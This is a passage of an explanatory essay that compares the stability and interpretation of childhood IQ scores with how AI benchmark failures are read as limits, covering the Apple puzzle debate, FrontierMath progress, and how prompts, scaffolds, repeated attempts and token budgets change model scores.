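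Binet thought the effect of having taken the test before would probably be smaller after a year, and that a new set of tests would be useful but not essential. His five children are too few to estimate the size of the effect in other children. When Terman retested eight normal children within a few weeks, they gained a little more than three months in mental age. Both results show that familiarity with the test can raise a child's score without any teaching.

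### How everyone can improve and nobody change places

Suppose that three children take the Binet-Simon tests at eight and again at twelve.

| Child | Mental level at 8 | IQ at 8 | Mental level at 12 | IQ at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 75 | 9 | 75 |
| Ben | 8 | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| Clara | 10 | 125 | 15 | 125 |

All three can do much more at twelve than they could at eight. Anna at twelve passes tests that Ben failed at eight. Yet their order and their IQs haven't changed, because IQ compares children with others of their age. Anna's IQ is the same even though she was two years behind Ben at eight and is three years behind him at twelve.

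A child with a constant IQ can therefore still be learning, and can also move to a different clinical grade. Lay., for example, would have moved up a grade soon after turning fourteen if her IQ had stayed at 56. Even if Terman was completely right about IQ, the old labels would have been temporary for some children.

When people take a test twice, psychologists use the correlation between the first and second scores to measure how well people keep their places relative to one another. The correlation is 1 if a plot of the second scores against the first forms a rising straight line, and about 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. Adding fifteen points to everyone's second score doesn't change the correlation, so it can be high whether the average rises a lot, falls a lot or stays the same.

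The best long-term evidence comes from Scotland, which gave an intelligence test to nearly all its eleven-year-olds born in 1921 and in 1936. Researchers in Edinburgh later found more than 1,600 of them and gave most of those people the same test again, with the same wording and time limits. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025) report the average scores, out of 76, in *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test*. The group born in 1936 averaged 49.3 at eleven, 64.6 at seventy and 62.7 at seventy-nine. Those born in 1921 averaged 46.6 at eleven and 59.5 at seventy-nine.

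People drop out of such studies as they fall ill or die, so it is safer to compare the same people at each age. The 119 from the older group who came to every session averaged 49.2 as children and 63.4 at seventy-nine. By ninety they had lost most of that gain, so the level of their scores is hard to describe as fixed.

Their rankings changed much less. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, cite correlations from the Scottish surveys of .67 between tests taken 59 years apart and .54 between tests taken 79 years apart. In another Scottish follow-up, children individually took a later version of Terman's test at eleven. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* reports a correlation of .72 between their IQs on that test and their scores on a reading test at seventy-seven. IQ at eleven correlated less strongly with tests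 of abstract reasoning, so part of the .72 may reflect that reading tests measure what people learned when young and still remember.

These figures probably understate how stable scores are by a little, since no test is perfectly reliable and the people who survive and volunteer tend to be more alike than the whole population. In a Finnish study, *Early Life Origins Cognitive Decline*, men took the same test at about twenty and at about sixty-eight, and their two scores correlated at .87. About 52 percent of the men declined, but the gains of others offset those losses, so the average score barely changed.

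### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but children who score well also tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies that tried to separate the two. They had 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people, and three kinds of study:

- Some studies took an early test score into account and then compared people who went on to have more or less education. An extra year went with a gain of 1.2 IQ points.
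- Others used changes in the law that forced some pupils to stay at school longer. These gave 2.1 points a year.
- The rest compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. These gave 5.2 points.

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different districts. Norwegian men took an intelligence test at about nineteen, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how researchers compared more than 100,000 of these men and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling. Whether a teenager got the extra schooling depended on his district, so his own ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

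The 5.2-point gain from the cutoff studies warrants more caution because many of the tests covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study of this kind that had followed the children into adulthood.

The 1.2 points may be too high for a different reason. If two boys both score 100 at eleven and only one later goes to university, the future student was probably a little more able than his score suggested, because the early test was imprecise. He will then do better on the later test even if university added nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this objection and finds that the apparent effect of higher education shrinks once the calculation allows for the error. The objection does not apply to the Norwegian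 result, because that comparison did not rely on an early test.

A gain of two to four points a year is worth having, but it would be rash to multiply it by twelve years of school, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up. They also couldn't tell whether schooling had raised general intelligence or a collection of particular skills. Binet had been unable to settle the same question about his special classes.

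### Gains that fade

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite reviews which found that the gains from preschool programmes tend to fade by early adulthood. The effects of ordinary schooling last longer. In the studies of changes in the law, they were no smaller at seventy-one than at eighteen, but in the studies that took an early score into account, they fell from about 2.2 points per year of schooling at eighteen to about 0.5 at eighty-three.

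It is uncertain why the effects of schooling last longer than those of preschool programmes. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that extra years at school lead people into more demanding jobs, which keep their abilities in use. When a preschool programme ends, the child goes back to the same surroundings as everyone else.

Fade-out can happen without children losing what they learned. For example, a child might reach a mental level of 4.4 at age four after a good programme, for an IQ of 110, and a level of 10 at age ten, for an IQ of 100. The child's mental level has risen by more than five years, but the advantage has gone because the other children have caught up. This is still a disappointment for anyone who hoped for a lasting lead, and it makes a rise measured straight after a programme poor evidence of a permanent one.

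### Does a low score show low effort?

Binet warned that witnesses make a child timid and that this lowers the result. Terman was more confident, writing that a competent examiner could keep a child's effort "at its maximum" and that a bad attitude should seriously spoil fewer than one examination in five hundred. He gave no data for this figure. He also told examiners to treat poor attention without an external cause as a symptom of low intelligence, not as an excuse. An examiner who followed that advice would seldom conclude that low effort had made a score misleading.

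In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled experiments that offered some test-takers money or other rewards for doing well. Rewards raised IQ scores by almost ten points on average, and by more among people who started with low scores. If that is typical, much of what looks like low ability on an unrewarded test is lack of interest. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac disputed this in 2022, after incentives added only two or three points in their experiments with adult volunteers.

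The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A reward can raise a score only if the person wasn't already trying their hardest. Adults who volunteer for a test probably are, but a bored or frightened child who has no choice about taking it may not be. The small effect in volunteers is therefore reassuring about studies of volunteers, but less so about a school that tests its most reluctant pupils or an institution that tests its inmates.

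### From a correlation to one child

Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies that had tested the same people more than once, with 87,408 participants in total. For twenty-year-olds retested after five years, the average correlation between scores was .76. It was much lower in preschool children and rose quickly through childhood. The researchers took .80 as the minimum correlation for making decisions about individuals. Children's scores can be expected to reach it only after the age of seven, and only over short intervals, while adults' scores meet it for more than five years. Many of the children Binet and Simon were sorting were close to seven.

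Even with a fairly high correlation, individual scores can change a lot. In the Scottish data, the correlation between scores at eleven and at about seventy was .67. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a child with an IQ of 85 would be expected to score about 90 at seventy, compared with others of the same age, with a typical error of about 11 points. About 18 percent of such children would end up above the average for their age, compared with about 82 percent of children who started at 115.

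The childhood score helps predict how these two groups will do later. But a school that told every child at 85 that they would always be below average would be wrong about nearly one in five of them. Some of those apparent changes would come from errors in the two tests rather than real changes in the people, though a school with only one result couldn't tell which. Researchers often have only one result as well. *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals* cites a review of nine studies that linked early IQ to how long people live, none of which had tested the children more than once.

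## Who reads AI benchmark results as limits, and how have such readings fared?

Terman forecast a boy's whole life from two tests. People who read an AI benchmark result can similarly generalize from one run to everything the model could ever do. They can also generalize from one model to every system like it, including systems that nobody has built yet. These two mistakes take different evidence to correct.

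### Three claims about one failure

Suppose a model, M, gets none of twenty hard geometry problems right. A reader might draw any of three conclusions.

| Claim | What it covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| M failed as tested | M in this run | A fault in the problems or the marking |
| M cannot do it | M under any test conditions | M solving the problems with another prompt, tool or budget |
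| Systems of this kind cannot do it | Every model of the kind, under any conditions | Any model of the kind solving the problems |

If a newer model, N, solves the problems, the claim about systems of this kind is false. But N's success doesn't show that M could have solved them, because N may have abilities that M lacks. Showing that M could have solved them requires a better result from M itself, which would also refute the broader claim, since M is a system of this kind.

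A claim about a kind of system also depends on how its author defines that kind. "Language models cannot do this" covers far more than "models released before 2026, working without tools, cannot do this". An author can often replace a refuted claim with a narrower one that still holds, but the narrower claim is less interesting.

### What researchers write about the models they test

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how well published research lets readers tell these claims apart. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law or education, and gave a numerical result. A language model from DeepSeek classified the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and Gringras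 and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check and correct the classifications.

The study compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a model's general ability as a single number from its results on many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication. Only 17 percent of the papers had tested the best model available.

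The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and whose model had an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure doesn't depend on assumed dates, but these papers may not be typical, since medical researchers stated the date far more often than researchers who tested programming. Overall, the typical paper tested a model that was already behind the best, by somewhere between a small amount and a full generation.

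In an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts, the conclusion was framed as being about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23 percent with each year of publication. The figure includes favorable conclusions, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring", so it does not measure how often papers claim that AI is incapable of something. Still, a doctor or an official who reads only the abstract will often find a claim about a kind of system when the experiment supports only a claim about a single model.

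The methods section may not give the test conditions either. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. Among papers that tested such a model, 2.2 percent of abstracts stated whether this mode was on. Abstracts are short, so some omissions are to be expected, but even among the full texts only 21.2 percent included this information. For models that can use tools, 5.6 percent of full texts stated whether the model had any.

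Gringras and Salahshoor also counted the papers that had three failings at once. These papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used a weak setup or left out key settings, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. In fields where readers would expect a human comparison, 8.9 percent of papers had all three failings. A looser definition of the third raises the share to 36.8 percent.

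The models tested in papers with negative conclusions seem to lag behind the best available by about as much as those in papers with positive conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor expected the negative papers to have used older models and registered that prediction in advance, but the data did not support it. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in the positive papers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

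The audit shows that much of the literature is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but not that its findings are wrong. In its words, "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". It did not rerun any of the experiments, so it does not establish how many of the negative results a newer model would overturn. Newer models will still fail some of the tasks that older ones failed.

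### Apple's four puzzles

Most overreach of this kind happens quietly, in the wording of an abstract. In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a much more prominent claim, and critics quickly examined it in detail. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
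- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. With n of each color, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, without tools, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

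On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

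As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Performance on the Tower of Hanoi did not improve even when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out.

"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The paper hedged this claim with "may" and acknowledged that its puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning. But the claim is still about a kind of system, and the evidence for it came from a handful of models that had to answer in one format.

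### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's most damaging point was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing at something impossible. They later revised their paper to analyze only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Most models still did badly, because their accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved.

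Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected the length of the answer. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000, which is over the token limit. The limit is a good reason to ignore the results for very large stacks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those above twelve disks. But it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where all 255 moves take about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

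Shojaee and colleagues had a strong answer to that suggestion. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, whereas a model that only cut a correct answer short would have made no illegal moves.

Ordinary slips are another possible explanation, since even somebody who understood the puzzle perfectly might lose track. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about an 8 percent chance of writing 255 correct moves in a row. But the same model would have about a 90 percent chance of getting 11 moves in a row right, so slips at that rate don't explain the failures on River Crossing.

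Both sides ran further tests. Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and it still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. With the randomness on, it solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. They also gave models the solution method for Checker Jumping, in case the Tower of Hanoi was too familiar for the method to help, and again saw no meaningful improvement.

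Lawsen changed the format of the answer instead, asking several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for fifteen disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. One of the successful models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested. They objected that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, and compared the exercise to a student using software in a mathematics exam meant to test working by hand.

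They have a point, but it shows that the two sides were defending different claims. Lawsen's result shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has some way of producing a correct solution to a large Tower of Hanoi. It does not refute the narrower finding that the model is unreliable at listing a few hundred moves without tools, which held up quite well once the impossible puzzles were excluded. Whether this unreliability reveals a barrier to reasoning depends partly on what counts as reasoning, and neither set of tests could establish what later models would do.

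A later result from another set of puzzles makes a fundamental barrier look less likely. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than a person, even in games it solved. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, in its better scaffold, scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize says that this is not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not. The games also differ from Apple's puzzles, and someone could argue that Astra is not the kind of system Shojaee and colleagues meant, but a defender of the barrier would then have to say what the relevant difference is.

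### FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5 percent to 97.6

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take a researcher in the field several days. Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best models solved about 5 percent. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported in mid-July that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3 percent, or three problems out of 48. Most other leading models scored zero. The article discusses current models, but someone who saw only the headline could take the result as a finding about AI in general.

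OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent of the Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that draws on OpenAI's tables. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

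The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems among the original 50 in Tier 4. Some of the early failures may therefore have been caused by errors in the benchmark. In January 2026, for example, Epoch found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, including those from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025.

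But the errors can't account for most of the rise. Of the 48 private problems in the original set, at least 29 needed neither correction nor removal. o4-mini solved only three private problems, so it solved at most about a tenth of those 29. Astra's 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain, so it missed at most one of the 29.

OpenAI's models might also have had an unfair advantage, because the company funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. Having the solutions does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch withheld.

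Anyone who took the July 2025 scores to mean that language models could not solve problems like these was proved wrong within fourteen months. But Astra's success does not show what o4-mini could have done. Only more tests of o4-mini could show whether a better scaffold or a larger budget would have taken it from three problems to ten, or whether three was close to its best.

On another Epoch benchmark, people did get more out of existing models. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that no mathematician has solved. No AI had solved any of them either until two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, obtained a solution to one from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then tried that problem in its own scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, models from three companies could solve it at least some of the time. Barreto and Price's success is direct evidence against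 any claim that GPT-5.4 Pro was unable to solve the problem.

### Limits that have lasted

The claims of inability that have held up better tend to be narrower. One is the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries failed to list the moves of medium-sized puzzles. Another comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which covers the easier Tiers 1 to 3 and models available in October 2025.

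Epoch ran GPT-5 on the same 290 problems 32 times. It solved 29 percent in a single run and 46 percent at least once in the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and the last, from 16 to 32, added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each, but it solved none. Across every run of every model Epoch had, 57 percent of the problems were solved at least once. Epoch estimated that this share would stay below 70 percent even with unlimited runs.

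This estimate is close to an upper limit in the sense defined earlier, because Epoch named the models and did many runs. It is still an extrapolation, and Epoch pointed out that its runs could not distinguish a problem GPT-5 has no chance of solving from one it would solve once in a thousand attempts. Higher scores from later models don't count against the estimate, because it covers only the models Epoch named.

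Epoch allowed for errors in up to 10 percent of the problems and concluded that about 20 percent were probably out of reach for the models of the day. The 2026 revision of the test corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43 percent. Some of the corrections may have been minor. But a correct solution earns no point if the official answer is wrong, so many of the problems that looked out of reach may only have been faulty. Epoch's estimate of how many points those models could score on the old test is still reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence of what mathematics they couldn't do.

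The best models still score very low on some tasks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To score a point, an AI has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They gave five AIs a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3 percent.

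That score is low partly because Adamczewski and Bloom chose only open problems, which excluded any that AI had already solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar calibre by then, so it would already be false to say that AI cannot solve problems of this difficulty. Astra's other 66 failures came with a budget of $300 a problem, and only further attempts with Astra itself would show how many of them a larger budget would change.

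## How much can one model's score rise without any change to the model?

A model's score can triple or hardly move, depending on the task and which test condition changes. In each comparison below, the model stays the same while the prompt, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts or the token budget changes.

### Eight worked examples

In 2022, researchers usually showed a language model a few solved mathematics problems before giving it a new one. These examples included only the answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps of the solution to eight such examples, which led the model to write out its own steps before answering. This raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent.

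Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps were responsible for the improvement, using another Google model, LaMDA. It solved 6.5 percent of the problems with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent when the examples included written steps. When a row of dots replaced the steps, it solved 6.4 percent, so a longer answer alone did not help. When the steps came after the answer, it solved 6.1 percent.

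The examples turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Wei and colleagues had reached 46.9 percent with the same model and eight worked examples.

The method did not help small models. The score of PaLM 8B, a much smaller version, fell from 4.9 to 4.1 percent, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The method also did not help PaLM 540B on single-step problems, where the model already scored 94.1 percent. Many recent models write out their reasoning without being asked, so this prompt probably adds much less today.

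In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best to write a prompt that worked and failed, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, their honest and fairly thorough attempts would have given a wrong picture of what the model could do.

### Tools and scaffolds

A tool helps when it supplies what the model lacks. Wei and colleagues ran a calculator over the equations in the models' written steps. PaLM 540B gained less than two points on GSM8K. UL2, a far smaller model, rose from 19.1 to 42.7 percent on a set of easier word problems, presumably because it often set up the right sum but miscalculated it. On GSM8K, UL2 rose only from 4.4 to 6.9 percent, since a calculator is of little use to a model that cannot set up the problem.

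The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists several large differences between scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 48 points.

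Liu and Han (2026) argue in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that such figures are hard to interpret because almost all come from single runs. Scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to six points. They therefore ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and reran each model with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within five points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold.

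One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in a scaffold called OpenCode than in the other two. Some of its responses hit the output length limit, and OpenCode does not let the model continue a response that has been cut off. Another was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other scaffolds over two runs on the 45 hardest tasks. That gap is six or seven tasks, and on the larger set the same two scaffolds were within two points of each other.

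Some of the biggest gains seem to come from fixing a faulty setup rather than improving a working one. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. A poorly connected scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, while replacing one good scaffold with another usually changes the score rather little. An evaluator who sees a low score should probably check the setup for faults before trying a more sophisticated one.

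Scaffolds also look minor when results are averaged over many models, but these averages can hide a model that does badly in a particular scaffold. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold, 2.7 percent to the model and 32 percent to the task. Yet in the same study, the model Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

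A new scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves while its total stays about the same, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). If a model solves tasks 1 to 50 in one scaffold and 26 to 75 in another, it scores 50 both times but solves 75 different tasks in total. Liu and Han's reruns suggest that some of this difference is luck, because the tasks that only a given scaffold solved changed from the first run to the second. Part of the benefit of a second scaffold may therefore just be the benefit of a second attempt.

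### From 2 percent to 87 percent

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, the probability that it fails all of 100 attempts is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. It therefore has about an 87 percent chance of solving the task at least once, though an evaluator who ran it only once would almost certainly record a failure.

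| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score a lot in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 independent attempts at each of the 300 programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt and 56 percent at least once in 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt.

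The formula applies to a single task, and using a benchmark's average score in it can give a result that is far too high. With p = 0.159 and k = 250, it gives almost 100 percent, while the actual score was 56 percent. The error arises because the model's chance of success varies between tasks. If a model has a 40 percent chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and no chance on the rest, its average score is 20 percent, for which the formula predicts 89 percent after ten attempts. But the model will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so it will score just under 50 percent.

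*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the SWE-bench Lite attempts and finds that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−0.12, so each doubling of attempts removes only about 8 percent of the unsolved tasks. The model solves the easier tasks early and has little or no chance of solving most of those that remain.

### When one success in a hundred is an ability

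Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94 percent chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten tries, even with no knowledge of the subject. A correct answer among many attempts is evidence of a useful ability only if a person or program can recognise it as correct.

For some tasks, it is easy to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can check a proof written in Lean. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, and finding the text proves that the attack worked. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt can do such tasks, at about fifty times the cost of one attempt. A company that wanted to rely on the 56 percent score from SWE-bench Lite would have a harder time, because the tests that identified the correct fixes came with the benchmark. A programmer with a new bug and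 250 proposed fixes would have to write tests or read a great deal of code.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much it matters that a model learns whether it was right. They let models submit several answers to the same task within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. (They left out the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by working through the options.)

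Even the 9.3 points are somewhat inflated, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader marks against doctors' criteria, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

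### What AISI found with larger budgets

McFadyen and most of those colleagues work at AISI, which ran the most detailed tests of token budgets in 2026. The main experiment used three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all in the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback and five without. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

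The researchers compared each model's score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with its score at a much larger budget. TerminalBench, one of the benchmarks in the table, consists of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
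| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, since McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve problems and give the gain as 11.7 ± 11.0.

The two programming benchmarks appear to gain almost nothing because their usual budgets can already be very large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, instead compares 1 million tokens with 10 million and gives a gain of about 25 percent on programming. It gives about 22 percent for mathematics and academic questions. These are probably relative increases, since the average FrontierMath score rose by 11.7 points to about 62, which is 23 percent above where it started.

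AISI also drew on earlier tests of cyberattack skills, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten models tested were still improving at the largest budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's analysis with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. It also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate.

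In an invented example, a model solves 20 percent of a benchmark with 1 million tokens per task and gains 4 points each time the budget doubles. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so the expected score is 20 + 4 × 3.3, or about 33 percent. Another 20 points would take five more doublings, or 320 million tokens per task. With this pattern, a fairly small increase in the budget can show that a score was too low, but finding out how much too low can take far more tokens.

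A second invented model might also score 20 percent at 1 million tokens but gain nothing from any larger budget. Readers can't tell the two models apart from a single score, and often can't tell which budget it came from. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of results on their five main benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

AISI saw the same steady growth in longer simulated attacks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes place on a simulated company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. The person running the attack needed no special skill to get this improvement, only more tokens.

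### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The relationship was roughly a power law, tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

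AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are very loose, because even with b = 1 an hour-long task would need only sixty times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than about a thousand times as many. The relationship also leaves out tasks that no model has solved, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

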